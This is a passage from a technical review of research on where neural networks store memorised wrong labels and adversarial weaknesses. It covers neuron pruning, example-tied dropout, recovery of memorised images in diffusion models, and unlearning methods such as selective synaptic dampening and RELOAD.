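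Rewinding tests what a layer does in the finished network. Maini and colleagues returned one layer to its state at an earlier epoch, left the others unchanged, and measured accuracy on the training images. The network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30, yet rewinding one of the final layers to an earlier epoch had little effect on accuracy for those labels. The layers that mattered varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50 (a deeper relative of ResNet-18), the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Much the same layers mattered for correctly labelled images as for wrongly labelled ones.

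Rewinding a layer might have little effect only because that layer had finished learning early. To rule this out, Maini and colleagues reset single layers and retrained each on correctly labelled images, with the others frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer had not been retrained on those images, so the other layers must already have contained the information. If the wrong labels don't return, the result is inconclusive, because the retrained layer may have found another way to fit the clean images. When one layer of the MNIST network was retrained, the network reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels partway through and under 10% at the end.

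Even a successful test shows only that the network does not need what that layer stores, since several layers may hold the same information or share the work. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) gives evidence of sharing in text classifiers. Retraining or swapping single layers did not make those networks forget flipped labels, and many layers together moved an example gradually from its original class to the new one. The paper also warns that the place where an example changes class may not be where the network memorised it. Baldock and colleagues and Maini and colleagues may therefore both be right, because a wrong answer can first appear in late layers even if it depends on weights throughout the network.

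### Zeroing neurons until a prediction flips

Since no layer stood out, Maini and colleagues turned to individual neurons. In most layers of these networks, a "neuron" here means a channel, the output of one filter. Starting from one training image, they looked for the neuron that mattered most to its prediction, set its output to zero, and repeated until the prediction changed. The neuron to remove at each step was

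$$(l,j)^{*}=\arg\max_{l,j}\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(L(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(x_k,y_k)\right)\right]_j$$

where l is the layer, j is the neuron within it, and the other symbols are as before. The first term favours neurons that the chosen image depends on, and the second protects the other training images. To stop the search from exploiting the network's ordinary weakness to small changes, they averaged its outputs over five noisy copies of the image.

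Maini and colleagues ran this on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. On average, they had to remove 5.1 neurons to change the network's prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten was enough. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was on average 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The removed neurons came from many layers, in similar proportions for both groups. They concluded that a small set of neurons, scattered through the network, is responsible for each memorised example.

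### Stored in those neurons, or merely fragile?

A flipped prediction does not prove that the removed neurons stored the example. Suppose the network's score for its predicted class exceeds the next-highest score by 6 for a clean image and by 2 for a mislabelled one. If each removal reduces this margin by 0.4, the clean image flips after about 15 removals and the mislabelled one after about five. These counts are close to the observed numbers, even though no neuron in this example is specific to a particular image. Removing fewer neurons would also do less harm to accuracy on the rest of the training set, so the difference in accuracy does not prove that the neurons stored the example either.

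Mislabelled images are likely to have small margins. Baldock and colleagues found that the later a prediction settled, the smaller its margin tended to be, with a correlation of −0.70 on CIFAR-10. They measured this on test images, which the network could not have memorised.

Pruning gives similar evidence. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of sparsity and looked for test images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the most common answer changed on about 10% of the test images. People who looked at a sample judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. Removing weights by size alone therefore tends to change the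 answers on odd images, even ones that were not in the training set. Hooker and colleagues pruned gradually during training, which gave the remaining weights time to adjust, so their results are only loosely comparable to those from zeroing neurons in a finished network.

The count of neurons can also be used to detect wrong labels, but this doesn't settle whether memorisation can be traced to particular parts of the network. When Maini and colleagues ranked images by the count, a mislabelled image ranked as more suspicious than a clean one 89% of the time. Ranking images by how late the network learned them, which doesn't measure location, scored 87%, and ranking them by how quickly the network forgot them when it stopped training on them scored 93%.

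A fair control would match images by margin. It would run the same search on a mislabelled training image, a correctly labelled training image and an unseen test image, all with the same margin. If the mislabelled image's prediction still flipped after far fewer removals than the others, fragility could not be the whole explanation. A second control would remove equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers, to check that the effect depends on which neurons are removed. Maini and colleagues report neither comparison. Their safeguards deal with random noise in the input and damage to predictions on other images, but not with the difference in margins.

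Another useful check is to test a method on a network where the location of the memorised information is known in advance. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes such a benchmark for language models and a second test that deletes the neurons a method has picked out. Deleting them often affected the model's memory of other passages too.

### Example-tied dropout

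Maini and colleagues also tried to choose in advance where memorisation would happen. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, a fixed share of the neurons in each layer stays on for every image. Each training image also gets its own small, fixed selection of the remaining neurons, which switches on only for that image. The network can then store the quirks of a single image in that image's selection, while features that many images share have to go through the common neurons. At test time, all the image-specific neurons are switched off.

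| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before → after switching off | Accuracy on clean training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the clean images the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Making the network smaller did not have the same effect. A sparse network and one with ordinary dropout, both with a comparable share of active neurons, still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels. As the common part grew from 10% to 60% of the neurons, the share of wrong labels that survived rose from 2.9% to 4.9% in one series and from 2.8% to 6.9% in another.

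These results are strong, but they show where memorisation can go when training provides a place for it, which ordinary training does not. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, also found that the method worked for random wrong labels but failed when an attacker had put the same small pattern on many training images to redirect them all to one class. Because many images share the pattern, the network learns it as a general feature, in the common neurons. The same might happen with adversarial changes, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that they can contain fragile features common to a whole class.

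*FairDropout* (2025) points out that the original tests used small networks and datasets, and adapts the method to help with under-represented groups. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tries a similar scheme in language models. With the set-aside neurons switched off, a model became much worse at predicting stories it had seen repeatedly, but predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model.

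### Images that survive pruning

The strongest evidence against localisation comes from image generators. A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the prompt. Some prompts make the model reproduce a training image almost exactly. Earlier researchers had found that switching off a few neurons could stop this. *Finding NeMo* (2024), for instance, traced several memorised pictures of people to one neuron, but the most strongly memorised prompts involved many neurons in several layers.

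Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the images had really gone. They pruned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with NeMo, which looks for neurons that are unusually active under the memorised prompt, and with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the activity of its input. They then looked for other embeddings that would bring an image back, by repeating the step

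$$e^{(i+1)} = e^{(i)} - \eta\,\nabla_{e}\,L_{\text{diff}}\big(x_{\text{mem}},\, e^{(i)};\, \theta_{\text{pruned}}\big)$$

where e is the embedding, η is the step size, and L_diff is the model's usual training loss on the memorised image. Fifty steps were enough. The table gives the share of images that the model reproduced closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model and images | Original prompt | Optimised embedding |
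|---|---|---|
| Pruned with NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| Unpruned, images it had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an important control. An embedding can describe almost any picture given enough steps, but that took more than 500, so the images recovered after 50 must still have been in the pruned model. Pruning had only stopped the prompts from producing them. Wanda did remove the images when it pruned ten times as many weights, but this made the model's other pictures substantially worse. Stable Diffusion v2.0 gave similar results.

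Kowalczuk and colleagues then asked whether the methods even choose the same weights each time. They found 100 different embeddings that all produced one memorised image, ran NeMo or Wanda on each, and compared the resulting sets of weights. For a given layer, their measure of weight agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|W_i\cap W_j|}{|W_i\cup W_j|}$$

where W_i is the set of weights chosen for embedding i, and n is the number of embeddings. If one embedding picks out weights 1, 2 and 3 and another picks out 2, 3 and 4, they share two weights out of four, and their agreement is 0.5. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the high values are partly an artefact, because the measure counts a layer as perfect agreement when the method chooses nothing there. Agreement for one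 image was also about the same as agreement across prompts for different images, which is hard to square with each image having its own set of weights.

This is good evidence that NeMo and Wanda do not find where an image is stored, but weaker evidence that no such place exists, since both methods choose weights by their activity and each examines only one type of layer. The remedy that worked does support the broader conclusion. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the whole model to produce similar but different pictures from the embeddings that had brought the images back. Afterwards, only 2% of the images remained recoverable, and picture quality did not suffer. Training a small set of added parameters instead did not work.

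It is uncertain how far this carries over to classifiers. A generator has to reproduce an entire picture, whereas a classifier has to attach one wrong label to one image, which takes much less information and might need far fewer weights. A classifier also has no prompt, so there is no separate route to the memory that pruning could cut. The test does carry over, so after removing the supposed memorising neurons, one should check whether the wrong label comes back when the image is cropped, shifted or slightly altered. This would need a control like the one for images the generator had not memorised, because an attack can make an undefended classifier assign almost any image to a chosen wrong class.

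### Memorisation and generalisation in the same neurons

Arithmetic makes it easier to tell a memorised answer from a learned rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. A network that learns the rule gets new sums right, but it can only memorise the wrong answers because they follow no rule.

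For this task, a network can represent the rule with waves, in which a neuron's weights rise and fall at a regular frequency as the input number increases. Liu and Lu broke each neuron's weights down into waves and kept only the strongest. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly. The original network had learned the rule, but the parts that fitted the wrong answers had masked it. The discarded waves, used alone, still reproduced many of the wrong answers and did poorly on new sums.

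Removing whole neurons worked much less well. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how closely their weights resembled a single wave, using the score

$$\text{IPR}_m = \left(\frac{\|\tilde{w}_m\|_4}{\|\tilde{w}_m\|_2}\right)^4$$

where w̃ is the list of wave strengths for neuron m. The score is high when one wave dominates. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, choosing the number that did best on held-back sums. Accuracy on new sums improved, especially when few answers were wrong, but by far less than with the filter. A second score, based on how strongly a neuron can affect the output, gave similar results. The likely reason is that a single neuron's weights contain both a wave that helps with the rule and an irregular remainder that fits wrong answers. Deleting the neuron removes both.

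*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same kind of task, found a cleaner split. When 35% of the training sums had random answers, the neurons formed two distinct groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Pruning the low-scoring neurons first made the network forget the wrong answers while it stayed accurate on new sums. Pruning the high-scoring ones first had the opposite effect. But these neurons squared their inputs, whereas most of Liu and Lu's used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and Liu and Lu's hardest tests had far more wrong answers. Whether neurons specialise seems to depend on such details, so other networks may not split as cleanly.

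Liu and Lu could use their filter only because they knew what form the rule would take, which nobody knows for photographs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) offer a more general method in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, and it works on combinations of weights instead of single neurons. They estimate how sharply the loss rises, averaged over many images, when the weights move in a given direction. This average is high for directions that matter for many images and low for those that matter for only a few. They removed directions with low averages from the first and last blocks of an ImageNet classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The classifier then reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% of the mislabelled images their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

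Recovering the true label is better evidence than a changed prediction, which could be any class. However, a cruder edit that kept only the largest components of the same weight matrices also cut reproduced wrong labels to 3.5% and recovered 58.9% of the true ones. Memorised labels may be so fragile that many different edits destroy them. Merullo and colleagues regard memorisation as hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through the network.

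### Which layers are susceptible to attack?

Researchers had asked a related question about adversarial examples before most of this work, without reference to memorisation. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided networks into six consecutive modules. They reset some modules of an ordinary network and retrained them on adversarial examples while freezing the others. They also retrained parts of a robust network on clean images.

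On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made a network much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images destroyed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. In ResNet-18, retraining the first layer produced the largest single gain, and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers. The middle modules mattered more on ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness.

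The "sufficient" part is doubtful. *Feature Purification* (2020) describes a similar experiment on a ResNet-34, where freezing robust early layers and training the later ones on clean images gave 0% robust accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also measured robustness only with PGD, saying they needed to compare layers rather than get exact figures.

A layer can be susceptible to attack without memorising, since a fragile feature can be common to thousands of images. In adversarial training, vulnerability and memorisation may even be in different layers. Ramkumar and colleagues found that resetting later layers reduced robust overfitting, while resetting early ones lowered robust accuracy on test images.

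### No direct test on adversarial examples

No published study appears to have traced memorised adversarial examples to particular parameters. Dong and colleagues and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* both examine robust overfitting in terms of labels and images, not weights.

Such a test is feasible. Dong and colleagues showed that adversarial training can fit random labels, so one could mislabel a tenth of the training images, train on attacks against them, and search for the neurons responsible for the wrong answers. The search would need the margin-matched images and random removals described above. It would also need a new attack after each deletion, since a neuron that matters for one altered version of an image may not matter for another. One would also have to measure robust accuracy on test images, because deleting neurons could remove the memorised labels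 without making the network harder to attack.

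## How are parameters that fit wrong labels found and corrected?

Wrong labels are easier to study than memorised adversarial examples, because researchers can add them to the training data and check whether the network reproduces them. Several groups have designed methods that restrain, remove or reset the parameters that fit wrong labels. Most are meant to improve accuracy on clean test images. They should also help against attacks if fitting wrong labels makes a network easier to attack.

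### Do wrong labels make a network easier to attack?

A large network can fit every wrong label in its training set and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it is no longer benign when there is an attacker. They identify label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability and support this with theory and experiments.

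A network that has memorised the label "truck" for the earlier cat photograph predicts "truck" in a small region around that photograph, although the surrounding images are all cats. A new picture of a cat will almost never fall in this region by chance, so clean accuracy barely drops. But if the new picture lies within ε of the mislabelled one, an attacker can move it into the region.

More training data makes the problem worse. Take a region of cat images so small that any two of them differ by at most ε, and let p be the chance that a random image falls inside it. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, and there are n training images, then

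$$\Pr[\text{the region contains a mislabelled image}] = 1-(1-\eta p)^n$$

If 10% of labels are wrong and each training image has a probability p = 1/10,000 of falling in the region, the chance that the region contains a mislabelled image is 39% for 50,000 training images and 99% for 500,000. If it does contain one, a network that has fitted every label is open to attack on every image in the region. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove the stronger result that fitting uniformly random label noise guarantees adversarial vulnerability if the training set is large enough.

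The argument is weaker for real photographs, which rarely lie within 8/255 of one another. Wrong labels can still do harm on CIFAR-10, because the pocket around a mislabelled image can contain more than the image itself. A network's inductive bias determines how it fills the space between training images, and Paleka and Sanyal show that this bias can make the effect of label noise much stronger. They also found that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones do, so experiments with random labels may exaggerate the problem.

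Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear models with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit noisy data perfectly, and they analysed the one with the smallest weights. They proved that in the benign case this model is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true rule behind the data is robust. To see how this can happen, write the fitted weights as w + v, where w is the true rule and v is whatever the model added to fit the noise. If the attacker's total change to the input has length at most ε, the largest shift in the output is

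$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\,(w+v)\cdot\delta \;=\; \epsilon\,\|w+v\|_2$$

With many dimensions, v can be nearly at right angles to almost every new input. Then v has almost no effect on clean predictions, but it still adds to the length of the weights, and the attacker exploits that length. The worked example at the start had a weight like this, on a feature present in only one training image.

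Hao and Zhang proved that, under suitable conditions, no single strength of penalty on large weights keeps both the clean error and the adversarial error small. The proof covers only linear models, but it is a reason to look for a more selective remedy.

These results count against Wei and colleagues' view that adversarial attacks have no obvious link to memorisation, at least where the network has memorised wrong labels. But Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, which makes sense if correctly labelled images also contain the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

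Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels already present in MNIST and CIFAR, and robustly trained networks did not fit some of them. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that plain adversarial training failed to learn random labels. Sanyal and colleagues' finding is less consistent with *Regularizing Hard Examples*, in which adversarial training did fit the hardest images. Adversarial training may resist wrong labels at first and fit them if it continues long enough.

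### Critical and non-critical parameters

Most methods for training with wrong labels rely on the order in which a network learns. According to *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a network first fits the correctly labelled examples, and at that stage it even predicts the true class of many mislabelled ones. It memorises the wrong labels later. The paper proves that this pattern occurs even in simple linear models. Early stopping uses this order, but the phases overlap, so the network has usually fitted some wrong labels by the time training stops.

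Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust early-learning*, tried to reduce the damage before that point. They assume that only some of a network's parameters are important for fitting correct labels, and that the others tend to fit wrong ones. At each training step they give every parameter the score

$$g_k = \left|\, w_k \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} \,\right|$$

where w is the parameter's value and L is the loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the parameter were zero. Parameters with high scores are "critical" and get the normal update. The rest get only weight decay, which pulls each one slightly towards zero. The share of critical parameters equals the estimated share of correct labels, so if 40% of the labels are wrong, 60% of the parameters are critical.

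Here is one step for four weights when half the labels are wrong. The learning rate is 0.1, and weight decay shrinks each weight by 1%.

| Weight | Gradient | Score | Status | New value | New value in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | Critical | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.400 | Critical | −0.296 | −0.296 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.100 | Non-critical | 0.0495 | −0.1505 |
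| 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.012 | Non-critical | 1.188 | 1.187 |

For the first weight, the gradient step subtracts 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the decay subtracts 0.009. The third weight has the largest gradient of the four, so ordinary training would move it furthest, but it is so small that its score is low and the method does not use its gradient. The fourth weight is the largest, but the loss barely depends on it, and the decay will slowly shrink it. The method recalculates the scores at every step, so a non-critical weight can become critical later.

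The score uses the gradient from all the training data, including wrong labels, so a weight that fits wrong labels can have a large gradient and be wrongly counted as critical. This matters less early in training, when the correct labels dominate, but it could matter a good deal later, because much of the gradient came from mislabelled images in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. The method therefore still needs early stopping. Higher accuracy would be evidence for the score itself only if choosing the same number of parameters at random gave lower accuracy.

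Xia and colleagues tested the method on images with simulated and real label noise. "Robust" in their title means accurate despite wrong labels, and they report accuracy on test images, not resistance to attack.

### Splitting each parameter in two

The method of Xia and colleagues classifies every parameter as either critical or non-critical. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) object in *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* that this loses useful information. The objection is reasonable because, in the arithmetic networks that Liu and Lu studied, the weights of a single neuron contained both the correct rule and the fit to wrong answers.

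Wang and colleagues instead write each parameter as a sum, w = σ + γ. The part σ is supposed to learn from the correctly labelled data, and γ is supposed to absorb the wrong labels. After training they throw γ away and use σ alone. Nobody tells the network which labels are wrong, so the method relies entirely on timing. It minimises

$$L(\sigma+\gamma) \;+\; \beta_1(t)\,\|\sigma-\sigma_{t-1}\|_2 \;+\; \beta_2(t)\,\|\gamma\|_2, \qquad \beta_1(t)=c_1t,\quad \beta_2(t)=t^{-c_2}$$

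where t is the epoch, σ_{t−1} is the value of σ after the previous epoch, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The second term makes it expensive for σ to change, and the third makes it expensive for γ to be anything but zero.

The loss L depends only on the sum of σ and γ, so its gradient is the same for both, and only the penalties determine which of them moves. With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 1, the penalty strength in epoch 1 is 0.01 on σ and 1 on γ, so most of the learning happens in σ. By epoch 100 the two strengths have swapped. σ then barely changes, and γ stores whatever the network learns next, which should be mostly wrong labels.

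Early stopping can only choose a point along the path that training takes. The decomposition is meant to bring σ closer to the best setting for clean data than any point on that path, by letting γ absorb part of the wrong labels' effect. Wang and colleagues report better performance than several leading methods on simulated and real noisy datasets. Like Xia and colleagues, they use "robustness" to mean resistance to wrong labels.

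However, networks also learn unusual but correctly labelled images late, so timing can't fully separate these images from those with wrong labels. γ would fit both, and removing it would erase what the network learned from the unusual images, probably lowering clean accuracy on rare cases. Robustness might fall only slightly, given the earlier results on removing hard images. Combining the decomposition with adversarial training would be a natural experiment, since robust overfitting also begins late in training.

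### Pruning neurons that respond to noise

In *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a trained network, identify the bad training examples, and prune the neurons that respond to them. They prune neurons in one fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The method has four steps.

1. For each training image, multiply each neuron's activity by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that activity. The size of the result, for whichever class gives the largest value, measures how much the neuron matters to the prediction. Each image now has a list of such values, called attributions.
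2. Sort the images into two clusters by their attributions, using a statistical model that treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. One cluster counts as high-quality data and the other as noisy.
3. Find the weighted sum of neuron activities that best predicts which cluster an image is in, and delete the 15% of neurons with the largest weights in that sum.
4. Fine-tune the network on the high-quality cluster, with a penalty for moving far from the pruned parameters.

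The third step is a linear regression:

$$\min_{T,u}\sum_{m}\left(z_m - T\cdot f_m - u\right)^2$$

where z is 1 for a high-quality image and 0 for a noisy one, f is the list of neuron activities for that image, T is the list of weights in the sum, and u is a constant. A neuron's score is the absolute value of its entry in T plus a multiple of u, but u is the same for every neuron in the layer and so doesn't affect the ranking.

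The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, with noise added to half of the training images. The table gives test accuracy for three training set sizes.

| Training images | Original network | Retrained from scratch on the high-quality cluster | Pruned, then one layer fine-tuned | Pruned, then all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.4% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 25,000 | 62.0% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
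| 12,500 | 56.2% | 58.3% | 60.7% | 61.2% |

On short recordings of spoken commands, pruning and fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% for retraining.

Jin and colleagues did not test the method behind these gains on wrong labels, though it may well work on them too. In the abstract, they describe the CIFAR-10 experiment as one with label noise, but in their description of the experiments they explain that only the inputs were noisy.

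It is also doubtful that the pruning produced the gains. Jin and colleagues tried four other rules for choosing which neurons to prune, all based on comparing how active each neuron is on noisy and on high-quality images. With 50,000 training images, all four reached 78.5% to 79.9% after full fine-tuning, close to the new rule's 80.2%. With 12,500 images, two of the four did better than the new rule. Jin and colleagues did not compare the pruned network with one fine-tuned on the high-quality images without pruning. The retrained network can't serve as that comparison because it trained for 60 epochs on the selected images alone, while the pruned network trained for 60 epochs on all the images and then 30 more on the selected ones.

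Accuracy fell immediately from 69.4% to 24.2% when the new rule removed its neurons, but only to between 41% and 55% with the other rules. With 12,500 training images, it fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Jin and colleagues interpret the large fall as a sign that the rule found the neurons most affected by noise. But removing neurons that mainly fit noisy images should do little harm to accuracy on clean test images. The regression suggests a simpler explanation. The score ignores the sign of a neuron's weight, so a neuron active mainly on good images scores as highly as one active mainly on noisy images, and the rule deletes both.

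The preprint of *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* contains no test with adversarial examples. The journal version adds results for several "test-time attack scenarios" and reports that the method generalises well under them. It also states that its tests consider only noise in the inputs, so the generalisation claim is much less specific than a robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack with a stated budget.

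### When only some of the bad examples are known

A company that finds bad data in its training set will rarely find all of it. If staff check a random tenth of the images and find 50 that someone has tampered with, there are probably about 450 more in the rest. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines how to repair a trained network in this situation. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained network. Most research on it concerns privacy, where the company knows exactly which examples to remove because people have asked it to delete their data.

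For privacy, the ideal is to retrain from scratch without the deleted examples, and most unlearning methods are designed to approximate this with less compute. This is the wrong ideal when some bad examples haven't been found, because they stay in the training set and the network learns the same mistake from them again.

Goel and colleagues tested this with two kinds of tampering.

- **Poisoning.** An attacker turns a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training images and gives them all the label of one class. The network learns to connect the white pixels, called the trigger, with that class. Anyone who adds the trigger to a new image can then control the prediction, and researchers call this a backdoor.
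- **Interclass confusion.** Half the images in each of two similar classes get the label of the other class. The classes were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100.

They poisoned 1% of the training images (500 in CIFAR-10) and varied the share of these bad images identified to each method from 10% to 100%. They measured accuracy on new images from the affected group (images with the trigger, or images from the two confused classes) and accuracy on everything else.

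Retraining from scratch had no effect on the backdoor unless it left out more than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, a hundred poisoned images remain in the CIFAR-10 training set, which is enough to implant the backdoor. The results followed the same pattern when the set started with only a hundred poisoned images. Retraining worked better on interclass confusion, where accuracy improved steadily as more of the mislabelled images were known. This makes sense because removing each mislabelled cat raises the proportion of cats that are labelled correctly, whereas no correctly labelled images contain the trigger.

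### Selective synaptic dampening

One method removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known. Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves no retraining. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, once on the known bad examples and once on the remaining data, and takes the ratio:

$$r_k = \frac{I_k(\text{known bad examples})}{I_k(\text{remaining data})}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{r_k}\,\theta_k \quad \text{if } r_k > \alpha$$

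Here I is the sensitivity, which the method estimates from squared gradients, θ is the parameter, α is a threshold, and γ sets the dampening strength. If α and γ are both 10, a parameter with a ratio of 5 stays as it is, one with a ratio of 40 shrinks to a quarter of its value, and one with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eightieth.

The method can work with so few known examples because the unknown poisoned images weaken the signal but are too few to hide it. If 50 of the 500 poisoned images are known, the other 450 make up 0.9% of the remaining data. A parameter that matters only for images with the trigger is then about 1/0.009 = 111 times as important for the known bad examples as for the rest, compared with a ratio of 1 for a parameter that matters equally for all images.

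| Method (CIFAR-10) | Removes the backdoor? | Corrects the confusion of cats and dogs? | Change in accuracy on other images, poisoning | Change in accuracy on other images, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known bad images | Only if more than 80% are known | Gradually, as more are known | +0.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Fine-tuning without the known bad images | Poorly | Only if a large share is known | +1.0 points | +0.8 points |
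| Selective synaptic dampening | Yes, even if 10% are known | No | −8.9 points | −1.6 points |

The dampening took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining, but it lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. Its results depended heavily on the choice of α and γ. Dampening also removed a backdoor from a network for medical images when few of the poisoned images were known. That task has only two classes, so pushing a prediction away from the wrong label moves it toward the correct one. SCRUB, a method that pushes predictions away from wrong labels, also worked well on that task after doing poorly on CIFAR-10.

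Selective synaptic dampening failed completely on interclass confusion. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while the confusion of two classes is spread over many. They compared the ratios and found that a few parameters had extreme values of around 800 with poisoning, while none reached 200 with interclass confusion.

Part of this difference might come from the amount of bad data. On CIFAR-10, the confusion test changed the labels of 10% of the images. If a tenth of those images are known, the rest make up 9% of the remaining data, and even a parameter that only fit wrong labels would have a ratio of about 11. But the method also failed on CIFAR-100, where both kinds of tampering affected 1% of the images, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation. A network also needs the parameters that separate maples from oaks to classify correctly labelled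 trees, so shrinking them damages its fit to both the wrong and the correct labels.

Together with the evidence on localisation, this suggests that the kind of error matters more than the fact that the labels are wrong. Selective synaptic dampening succeeded on a pattern shared by many images, where example-tied dropout failed. When the bad examples have nothing in common, there may be no small set of parameters for the method to dampen. In a later comparison on CIFAR-100, where the task was to forget a random 10% of the training images, the dampened network classified only 1% of the remaining training images correctly, no better than guessing. Poor tuning may explain some of the poor result, since the method is so sensitive to its settings.

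Goel and colleagues did not test resistance to adversarial examples. Accuracy on images with the trigger measures resistance to a different attack, in which the attacker plants a weakness during training and always uses the same pattern. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses the network already has, using a change tailored to each image.

### Unlearning without the bad examples

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made the CIFAR-100 comparison in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. They were concerned that a company must keep the data it has promised to delete until unlearning is finished. Their method, RELOAD, lets the company delete the data immediately. RELOAD needs only the trained network, the remaining data, and the gradient of the loss on the full training set, saved at the end of training.

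That gradient is a sum over examples, so subtracting the part that comes from the remaining data gives the part that came from the deleted examples:

$$\nabla L(\text{deleted}) = \nabla L(\text{all}) - \nabla L(\text{remaining})$$

RELOAD uses this difference to take one step that raises the loss on the deleted examples. It then gives each parameter a "knowledge value",

$$\mathrm{KV}_k = \frac{|\nabla_k L(\text{deleted})|+\varepsilon}{|\nabla_k L(\text{all})|+\varepsilon}$$

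where ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the attacker's budget. It resets the parameters with the lowest values to fresh random numbers and fine-tunes the whole network on the remaining data.

RELOAD resets the parameters with the lowest values, while selective synaptic dampening targets those to which the bad examples are most sensitive. Newatia and colleagues reset the lowest because they reason that a small gradient on the deleted examples means the parameter already fits them well. The two methods also combine the examples differently. If one deleted image pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1, RELOAD adds the pushes and gets zero, while selective synaptic dampening squares each push before averaging and gets 1.

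But a parameter can also have a small gradient because it has no effect on the deleted examples. If ε = 0.001, a parameter that affects no image has both gradients at zero and a knowledge value of 1. A parameter with a gradient of 0.5 on the deleted examples and 0.001 on the full set has a value of about 250. RELOAD would reset the useless parameter first. An experiment on images of house numbers also suggests that the resets are not very precise. When Newatia and colleagues made a network forget the digit 8, the reset left it giving nearly every image the same answer, "2" in one run and "8" in another. Fine-tuning then restored its ability to recognize the other digits.

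The method nevertheless did well in tests of forgetting. After removing a random 10% of the training images on CIFAR-100, its accuracy on those images was within 0.3 points of that of a network retrained without them, and it kept 99.6% accuracy on the rest. Some of the comparison figures may be wrong, because six of the rival methods have identical accuracies on the remaining data for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which looks like a copying error.

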